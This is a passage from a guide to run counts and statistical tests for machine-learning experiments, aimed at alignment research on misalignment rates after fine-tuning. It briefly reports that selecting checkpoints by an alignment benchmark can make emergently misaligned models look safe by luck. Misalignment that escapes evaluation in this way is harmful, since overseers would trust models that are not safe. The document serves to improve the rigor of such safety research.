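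Picard trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so most seeds gave similar results. But the worst seed reached 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a gap of 1.82 points, which Picard says the computer vision community would widely consider significant. When Picard fine-tuned pretrained models on the larger ImageNet dataset with 50 seeds, the standard deviation fell to about 0.1 points and the gap to between 0.37 and 0.46 points.

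Picard concludes that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan's later work on the same test images makes this doubtful, since nearly all the spread in accuracy came from which images each model happened to get wrong. The best of Picard's 10,000 models would probably lose much of its lead on new images. Picard's study used modest compute, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy roughly matched the best results of 2016.

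Picard also worries that researchers across the field search seeds without intending to. They adjust a model many times before submitting a paper, and even an adjustment with no real effect gives them a new random draw. Major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and reviewers favor the best results. Picard suspects that this selection inflates many published results, but did not measure by how much.

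*Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) describes a search over seeds as a hidden multiple comparison. Any procedure that scores several candidates noisily and keeps the highest will overestimate the winner, and researchers often don't think of seeds as candidates. Choosing by the highest score also favors recipes whose scores vary widely between runs. Suppose recipe A averages 20% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and recipe B averages 18% with a standard deviation of 8. The best of five runs will average 22.3% for A and 27.3% for B, so the worse recipe will usually look better.

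One study trained three reinforcement learning algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each and had every trained model play 100 rounds. In one case all ten models had similar score distributions, so a few rounds from each could have made the seeds look different. In another, the individual models' scores fell into two clusters, and the reported average of 2,425 was among the least common scores. The study recommends publishing the whole distribution and correcting for the choice of model, for example by scoring the chosen model again on new rounds. Rescoring removes the luck in the test but not the luck in training, so the new score is a fair estimate for that model and still too high for the training recipe.

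Selection still distorts a comparison when several selected runs are averaged. Henderson and colleagues complained in 2017 that reinforcement learning papers often reported only the top few of their runs. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulates this practice with 500 fine-tuning runs of one image classifier. In each trial, the researchers drew ten runs, called the best three a "new method" and compared them with three random runs. With ordinary training, the "new method" won 34.5% of the time under a common informal rule that the two averages must differ by more than their standard deviations combined. A paired t-test gave a significant difference 14.1% of the time, nearly three times the intended rate.

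A respectable argument for choosing the best seed is that users get one model, not an average over models. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) recommends tuning the seed like any other setting, and considers it risky to fix a single seed just to make results replicable. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers in Bethard's survey used seeds in a risky way. Tuning the seed makes sense for a company choosing a model to release. It can also make sense in alignment research when a team needs one clearly misaligned model to test a detection method on, but the team can't use that model's misalignment rate as an estimate of what the training usually does.

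### Checkpoints and settings

Choosing the best checkpoint of one run also inflates the score, but by less, because neighboring checkpoints have similar weights. If n scores have equal means and a correlation of ρ with each other, the expected excess of the best one is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). On average, the best of eight independent runs is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight checkpoints with a correlation of 0.75 is 0.71 above. Roth found that using test data to decide when to stop training raised AUC by 0.008 on average.

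In alignment work, choosing among checkpoints can also make a model look safer than it is. Schreiber and Goldstein report that in five of seven cases of emergent misalignment, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill and no significant misalignment. They chose the latest checkpoint that passed an alignment benchmark, which favors checkpoints that passed by luck, and then used the same benchmark to call it safe. Testing these checkpoints on new completions would probably show that some are misaligned.

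Tuning one condition more than its control favors that condition in two ways. Each extra learning rate gives it another random draw from which to pick the best result, and some learning rates really are better than others. Research on LoRA variants shows how large the second effect can be. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that many variants beat ordinary LoRA at low learning rates, where ordinary LoRA learns too slowly, but that the gains often disappeared after a full search of the settings. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tuned ten LoRA methods under one protocol and concluded that improper learning rates had given "a false sense of LoRA advancements".

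An alignment team might train models on insecure code with ten different settings, pick the settings that produce the most misalignment, and train one control on secure code with those settings. Although the settings match, the comparison is biased because the insecure model is the highest of ten draws and the control is a single draw. With a σ_run of 5 points, the expected gap is 7.7 points even if neither the data nor the settings affect misalignment. To avoid this bias, the team can use the search only to choose settings, then train both conditions again with new seeds and report only the new runs.

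### The significance filter

Selection also happens when nobody reruns anything, because researchers and journals pay more attention to significant results. Suppose condition A really produces 3 points more misalignment than condition B, σ_run is 5 points, and a team trains three models per condition. The standard error of the difference is 5 × √(2/3), or 4.1 points. A z-test, which treats σ_run as known, requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, or 8.0 points. Every positive result that passes is therefore at least 2.7 times the true effect. (A t-test has no fixed cutoff, since a smaller difference can pass if the runs happen to lie close together.)

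van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that this exaggeration always grows as power falls. In the example, power is 11%, and their formula gives an average exaggeration of 3.3 times among significant results, so the typical published effect would be about 10 points. They also proved that confidence intervals become unreliable after this selection when power is below 50%. Here, only 75% of the 95% intervals that accompany a significant result would contain the true effect.

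Some significant results have the wrong sign. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on comparisons between language-processing systems, calls this a Type S (sign) error and exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error. With three runs per condition, about 3% of the significant results in the example have the wrong sign. With one run per condition and a σ_run taken from elsewhere, the cutoff for significance rises to 13.9 points, so significant results exaggerate the true effect at least 4.6 times, and 12% of them have the wrong sign.

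The exaggeration can also make later studies too small. Van Zwet and Cator note that medical researchers often use the effect from a significant pilot study to decide how large the main trial should be. The number of runs needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a team that plans for a 10-point effect when the true effect is 3 points will train about one eleventh of the models it needs.

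## How many runs a claim needs

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference, the spread between runs (σ_run) and the risk of error the team accepts. A short formula relates these quantities, but its result is only as reliable as the estimate of σ_run, and small teams usually have a poor estimate.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a team does R runs in each of two conditions and samples enough answers to make sampling error negligible. Each condition's mean has a standard error of σ_run/√R, and the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ_run√(2/R). Let Δ be the true difference, in the same units as σ_run.

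At a significance level of α, the measured difference is significant if it exceeds z_α/2 standard errors in either direction. Here z_α/2 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2, which is 1.96 for the customary α of 0.05. If Δ lay exactly on this threshold, half of all measured differences would pass. To reach a power of 1 − β, where β is the probability of missing the difference, Δ has to lie another z_β standard errors higher. The value of z_β is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. This gives

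Δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) · σ_run√(2/R)

and solving for R gives the runs needed per condition:

R ≈ 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²σ_run²/Δ²

If σ_run is 5 points, a team needs 16 runs per condition to detect a difference of 5 points with 80% power, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Verma gives the same run counts, based on a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds in the book's own experiments.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they needed 11 runs per condition for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. These numbers come from the same formula, with 90% power and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. At 80% power, they would have been 8 and 30.

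### Correcting for small samples

The formula treats σ_run as known, but a real test estimates it from the same few runs. The t-distribution accounts for this by raising the threshold, more so with fewer runs. The table compares the two calculations.

| True difference, if σ_run is 5 points | In units of σ_run | Formula, 80% power | t-test, 80% power | t-test, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
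| 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 44 | 45 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 99 | 100 | 133 |

The correction usually adds only one run, but that matters when there are few to begin with. With four runs per condition, a t-test detects a difference of 2σ_run only about 65% of the time, not 80%.

Strictly, the calculation should use the standard deviation of the run scores, which includes some sampling error. With 1,000 answers per run and a misalignment rate of 20%, that standard deviation is 5.2 points instead of 5, and the required number of runs rises from 17 to 18.

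A team whose budget fixes the number of runs can use the same calculation to find the smallest difference it could detect. At 80% power, that difference is about 3σ_run with three runs per condition, about 2σ_run with five, 1.3σ_run with ten and 0.9σ_run with twenty. Many published comparisons use only a few runs. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) looked at 18 papers from a 2022 machine-learning conference that used simulated robots like HalfCheetah. Eleven of them used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten.

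Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, estimated power by simulation. They recommend about 100 runs to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, 20 for one standard deviation and 5 to 10 for two. The t-test calculation gives 64, 17 and 6. Most of the gap arises because they tried no sample sizes between 50 and 100 runs. For the smallest difference, 50 runs gave 69% power and 100 gave 94%, so 100 was the first size they tried that passed 80%. The t-test calculation and the simulation agree when the number of runs is the same. For example, both give 79% power for five runs and a difference of two standard deviations.

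One of their results is harder to reconcile with the formula. They ran two real algorithms 192 times each, found a difference of 0.93 standard deviations, and concluded that 10 to 15 runs would give 80% power, but the t-test calculation gives 20. Planning for 20 is safer, because in their own simulations ten runs detected a slightly larger difference only 54% to 66% of the time, depending on the shape of the distribution.

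### A pilot gives a poor estimate of σ_run

The usual advice is to put the standard deviation s of a few pilot runs into the formula, but with so few runs s can be far from the true value, σ_run. If the scores are normally distributed, (R − 1)s²/σ_run² follows a chi-square distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.051 and 7.38, so the 95% interval for σ_run extends from s√(2/7.38) to s√(2/0.051), or from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

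The last column below shows how this affects a plan if the pilot estimate is 5 points and the team wants to detect a difference of 5 points. The formula gives 16 runs in this case.

| Pilot runs | 95% interval for σ_run, as a multiple of the estimate | Runs per condition that the team might really need |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 5 to 620 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 6 to 130 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 8 to 53 |
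| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 10 to 34 |

Small pilots also tend to underestimate the standard deviation. With three runs, the estimate is too low 63% of the time. Colas and colleagues (2018) give an example in which the true standard deviation is 1. About one in six five-run pilots would estimate it at 0.6 or less. A team that got 0.6 would plan 7 runs per condition to detect a difference of 0.9 with a one-sided test, but it would need 17. With 7 runs, it would detect the difference only about half the time.

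In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) calculated from two runs of each of two training methods that they needed 12 runs. Their variance estimate was so uncertain that anything from 4 to 3,542 runs was plausible. They recommend planning with an upper confidence bound on the variance instead of the estimate, which greatly reduced the number of experiments with too few runs in their tests. For example, after a five-run pilot, an 80% upper bound on the standard deviation σ_run is 1.56 times the estimate, which raises the number of planned runs from 16 to 39.

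Colas and colleagues recommend 20 pilot runs, which is more than most alignment studies do in total. A study with fewer runs can instead pool its estimate of the spread across conditions. Six conditions with three runs each give 12 degrees of freedom, and the interval for a shared σ_run narrows to between 0.7 and 1.7 times the estimate. Pooling assumes that results vary equally from run to run in every condition, which is unlikely if some conditions have misalignment rates near zero.

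The difference measured in a pilot is an even worse guide than its spread for choosing the number of runs. Colas and colleagues (2018) compared two versions of DDPG with five runs each and measured a difference of 1,382 in return. Taking this as the true difference, they calculated that ten runs per version would be enough, and with ten runs the difference was significant (p = 0.0037). But the pilot's 95% interval ran from about −360 to 3,130, so the true difference could easily have been much smaller, and ten runs far too few. It is safer to set Δ to the smallest difference that would matter for the conclusion.

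### Welch's t-test and the bootstrap

Welch's t-test divides the difference between the two means by √(s_A²/R_A + s_B²/R_B), where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the run scores in the two conditions and R_A and R_B are the numbers of runs. It allows the standard deviations to differ, so it suits alignment experiments, where a control may stay near 2% in every run while the misaligned condition varies widely.

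The added flexibility of Welch's test reduces its power only when there are very few runs. In the 2019 simulations by Colas and colleagues, with a difference of two standard deviations and three runs per condition, Welch's test had 37% power and the standard test had 47%. With five runs, the figures were 77% and 79%.

Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's test to the others because its false positive rate stayed closest to the intended 5%. The rate still rose to about 10% when one distribution was skewed, even with many runs. Misalignment rates near zero are probably skewed, since they can't go below zero and an occasional run may score high. Colas and colleagues suggest a stricter significance level, such as 0.01. Using 0.01 raises the number of runs needed to detect a difference of one σ_run from 17 to about 25.

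They advise never using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs. Its intervals are too narrow when there are few runs, so they exclude zero too often. In a calculation for normally distributed scores with no true difference between conditions, a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference between two means excludes zero about 12% of the time with five runs per condition, 8% with ten, 6% with twenty and 5.5% with fifty, when the rate should be 5%. The limit of 50 is strict, since the error is already mild with 20 runs, but most alignment studies have five or fewer.

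Testing several recipes against one control makes a false positive more likely, whichever statistical test is used. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0083, and detecting a difference of one σ_run takes about 26 runs per condition instead of 17.

### The exact permutation test

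An exact permutation test goes through every possible labeling of the runs, so its smallest p-value depends only on how many there are.

| Runs in each condition | Possible labelings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 and 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

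When the groups are equal in size, swapping all the labels gives a difference of the same size in the other direction, so at least two labelings always count. Adding a fourth run to just one condition avoids this and lowers the minimum p-value from 0.10 to 0.029. Three runs per condition cannot give a significant result, however large the effect. Four per condition can give one only if every run in one condition outscores every run in the other.

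The p-value of 0.008 that Jose and Stastny got from four runs against five would just survive a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons.

Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs because theirs gave too many false positives in small samples. Enumerating every relabeling avoids this problem. Their program used random relabelings, and with two runs per condition and a true difference of half a standard deviation, it gave significant results in about 30% of comparisons. An exact test can't give a significant result with so few runs because its p-value is never below 0.33. The program probably mishandled relabelings that tie with the observed one. Mathieu and colleagues explain that a permutation test keeps its false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of runs, provided that the two conditions have identical score distributions.

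Enumerating every relabeling doesn't fix a permutation test when two conditions have the same mean but different spreads. Suppose three runs come from a condition with a standard deviation of 8 points and twelve from a condition with a standard deviation of 2. The true standard error of the difference is √(64/3 + 4/12), or 4.7 points. Shuffling the labels mixes the two groups and in effect swaps their sizes, so the test uses a standard error of about √(64/12 + 4/3), or 2.6 points. Chance differences therefore look nearly twice as extreme as they are. If the more variable condition had the twelve runs, the test would be too cautious.

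The two standard errors match when the groups are the same size, and *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) shows that in large samples the distortion disappears if either the sizes or the variances are equal. Simulations in *Fast Approximation of Small p-values in Permutation Tests by Partitioning the Permutations* (2016) support this, but their smallest groups had 20 observations. With very small groups, the permutation test can still give too many false positives. Suppose four control runs all score almost exactly 10%, and four runs of another recipe vary symmetrically around 10%. All four will land on the same side of the controls one time in eight, and each time the test will give p = 0.029, so the false positive rate is 12.5%. Welch's test would keep it near 5% if the varying scores follow a bell curve.

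The *studentized* permutation test, which *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) credits to earlier work by Chung and Romano, is a partial remedy. It divides the difference by its Welch standard error before comparing it with the relabeled versions. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), this test remains exact when the distributions are identical and becomes valid for comparing means as samples grow, though the large-sample guarantee is of limited use to a team with four runs.

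A reasonable practice for small alignment studies is to plan equal numbers of runs, choose Welch's test as the main analysis in advance, report an exact permutation test as a check, and publish every run's score. If the two tests disagree, readers can usually see why from the scores. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the four document-trained runs had a wider range than the five others (0.18 against 0.11). A permutation test gives too small a p-value when the smaller group varies more, but the effect is slight with groups of four and five.

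### Claims of no difference

To support a claim that two recipes are equivalent, a team has to choose in advance a margin δ below which it considers a difference unimportant, then show that the true difference lies within it. The standard method is to run two one-sided tests, one against a difference of −δ and one against +δ. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ.

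If the two recipes are truly identical, Knopov and Shvai's formula for the runs needed per condition is, in the notation used here,

R ≥ 2(z_α + z_β/2)²σ_run²/δ²

At 80% power, z_α is 1.64 and z_β/2 is 1.28. With a σ_run of 5 points and a correction for small samples, the formula gives 18 runs for a margin of 5 points and 49 for a margin of 3. If the recipes differ slightly, the team needs more runs. Knopov and Shvai don't rely on the formula when it gives fewer than five runs per condition, and they advise using five instead.

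An experiment comparing two ways of training an image model shows how little two runs per method can establish. The methods' AUC scores differed by 0.006, and a test for equivalence within 0.01 gave p = 0.33. In a later simulation based on the variance of those runs, an experiment with two runs per method showed equivalence only about 3% of the time, so the original failure was almost no evidence about the methods.

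Many safety claims need only a single one-sided test. For example, a team that wants to show that a cheaper training recipe does not *raise* misalignment by more than 5 points needs 14 runs per condition instead of 18.

### Splitting a budget between runs and answers

Each run costs money to train, and each answer costs money to generate and judge. Let c_run and c_answer be these costs. With n answers from each of R runs, a condition costs R(c_run + n·c_answer), and its mean has a variance of (σ_run² + σ_answer²/n)/R. For a total budget C, R is C/(c_run + n·c_answer), so the variance becomes

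(σ_run² + σ_answer²/n)(c_run + n·c_answer)/C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on n. One is n·σ_run²·c_answer, which grows with n, and the other is σ_answer²·c_run/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of answers per run:

n* = √((c_run/c_answer) · (σ_answer²/σ_run²))

The total budget doesn't appear in the result. A richer team should do more runs with the same number of answers from each.

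Suppose that a LoRA run costs $20, each answer costs 1 cent to generate and judge, σ_run is 5 points, and σ_answer is 40 points, as it is when 20% of answers are misaligned. Then n* is √(2,000 × 64), or about 360 answers. The table shows what a budget of $240 per condition buys.

| Answers per run | Runs | Cost | Standard error of the mean, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | $226 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 11 | $231 | 1.9 |
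| 360 | 10 | $236 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 8 | $240 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | $240 | 3.5 |

Anything from 100 to 1,000 answers per run works nearly as well as the optimum, so a rough guess at σ_run is enough to choose the number. Collecting 10,000 answers from each of two models, however, is a costly mistake. If a run cost $500, the best number would be about 1,800 answers per run, because more expensive runs justify more thorough testing.

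### Smaller models and steadier measures

A team can do more runs with a smaller model, but the effect and σ_run may not carry over to a larger one. On one task, Jordan's estimates of the true spread between runs differed tenfold between two sizes of BERT. A sensible approach is to establish the effect with many runs of a small model, then do a few runs of the large one to check whether the effect is similar in size.

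The number of runs needed depends on the square of σ_run, so lowering σ_run can save more than lowering the cost of each run. Verma reports that storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced the standard deviation between seeds to about a third of its original value, and the seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7. But estimates of σ_run are noisy. With three runs per setting and no real difference in σ_run between two settings, one estimate would be at least three times the other in a fifth of comparisons. A change that makes training steadier may also shrink the effect being measured, in which case the team gains nothing.

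The number of runs a claim needs depends on the ratio Δ/σ_run, which can differ greatly between measures taken on the same models. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment, the length of the reasoning changed by about 80 standard deviations and accuracy by less than one. Averaging several measures, as Jose and Stastny did with ten, can raise the ratio if the measures don't all rise and fall together from run to run. The team has to choose the measure before seeing the results, or it will be selecting the best of several noisy scores.

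### Matched seeds

A team that uses the same seeds in both conditions can compare the runs in pairs. If the scores of runs that share a seed have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the team would need about half as many runs.

Pairing also leaves fewer degrees of freedom. A paired t-test on five pairs has 4, whereas an ordinary t-test on the same ten runs has 8, so the two-sided 5% significance threshold rises from 2.31 standard errors to 2.78. With five runs per condition, pairing typically gives a narrower interval only if ρ is above about 0.31. A paired permutation test, which swaps the two labels within each pair, has only 2⁵ = 32 possible labelings for five pairs, so its smallest two-sided p-value is 0.06, and it needs six pairs to go below 0.05.

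A shared seed often produces a much lower correlation than 0.31. In Dodge and colleagues' experiments on MRPC, fixing the data order lowered the standard deviation only from 6.1 to 5.9 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.06 between runs with the same order. Those runs also shared their data and settings. Two conditions with different training files have less in common, because the same seed puts different examples in each position. Rounding differences can weaken the correlation further. Colas and colleagues treat runs of different algorithms as unpaired.

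Pairing works much better when the paired runs share an earlier stage of training, as in Sellam and colleagues' comparison of BERT models before and after further training. An alignment team could do something similar by training several starting models and applying both recipes to each. The choice of whether to pair belongs in the experiment plan, because trying both paired and unpaired analyses and reporting the more favorable one produces extra false positives.

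### Adding runs under a fixed rule

A team planning 17 runs per condition could save some by testing early, since the first five might settle the question, but it has to correct for testing more than once. If it tests at the 5% level after 5, 10 and 15 runs and stops at the first significant result, its false positive rate is about 11%. To keep the rate at or below 5%, the team can fix the number of tests in advance and divide the 5% among them. For instance, it could test once after five runs per condition and once after ten, with a threshold of 0.025 each time.

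AdaStop applies this idea to permutation tests. The team chooses a batch size N and a maximum number of batches K. After each batch, the program compares the total difference so far with the totals produced by relabeling runs within each batch. It sets a threshold that at most a fraction α/K of the relabelings would cross for the first time at that batch. If the observed difference crosses the threshold, the experiment stops.

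Mathieu and colleagues recommend setting the maximum number of runs per condition to 30 or more (N × K ≥ 30), because with fewer runs the test may detect differences in the shape of the distributions instead of their means. Comparisons often need fewer runs than the maximum. When they compared the algorithm SAC with three others, five runs each were enough to separate it from one competitor on HalfCheetah, and ten each were enough to separate it from two on Hopper.

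With batches of five and a maximum of six batches, the first threshold is 0.0083, and the smallest possible p-value for five runs against five is 0.0079. A two-condition comparison can therefore stop after the first batch only if the two sets of scores don't overlap, which is a sensible standard for stopping so early.

Under any stopping rule, an experiment that stops early because the difference is large tends to overstate that difference, for the same reason that significant results from small studies do. A non-significant result after the maximum number of runs isn't evidence that two algorithms perform equally well, although Mathieu and colleagues describe SAC and another algorithm as performing equally on Hopper after 30 runs each.

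### Recommended numbers of runs

The table assumes 80% power and a 5% significance level unless otherwise noted. Every run starts from the same model, uses the same data and has at least several hundred answers. For steering, each independently made vector counts as one run. Effect sizes are in units of σ_run, so a team with only a rough estimate of σ_run should plan for a smaller effect than it expects. For outcomes that either appear in a run or don't, Fisher's exact test compares the counts of runs and gives the probability of a difference at least as large arising by chance.

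| Claim | Effect size | Runs per condition | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe can produce a behavior | Clearly above the original model | 1 | The judge is reliable; the claim doesn't cover cause or frequency |
| Most runs of a recipe show a behavior | Every run shows it | 6 | The team defined the behavior in advance; 6 of 6 gives a lower limit of 54% |
| Most runs of a recipe show a behavior | True share of 90% | 12 | At least 10 of the 12 runs must show it; power is 89% |
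| A behavior appears in more runs of A than of B | 80% of runs against 20% | 12 | Fisher's exact test |
| A recipe's average rate, within a margin | Margin of 1σ_run | 7 | Bell-shaped scores; 95% interval; the sample's spread equals σ_run |
| A recipe's average rate, within a margin | Margin of 0.6σ_run | 14 | Same |
| The rate is higher after training than before | 2σ_run | 5 | The team has measured the original model precisely; the claim doesn't separate the data's effect from that of fine-tuning in general |
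| The rate is higher after training than before | 1σ_run | 10 | Same |
| A and B have different average rates | 3σ_run | 4 | t-test; bell-shaped scores with equal spread; one planned comparison |
| A and B have different average rates | 2σ_run | 6 | Same |
| A and B have different average rates | 1σ_run | 17 | Same |
| A and B have different average rates | 0.6σ_run | 45 | Same |
| A and B differ by less than a margin | Margin of 2σ_run | 6 | Two one-sided tests; the true difference is zero; the team chose the margin in advance |
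| A and B differ by less than a margin | Margin of 1σ_run | 18 | Same |
| A and B differ by less than a margin | Margin of 0.6σ_run | 49 | Same |
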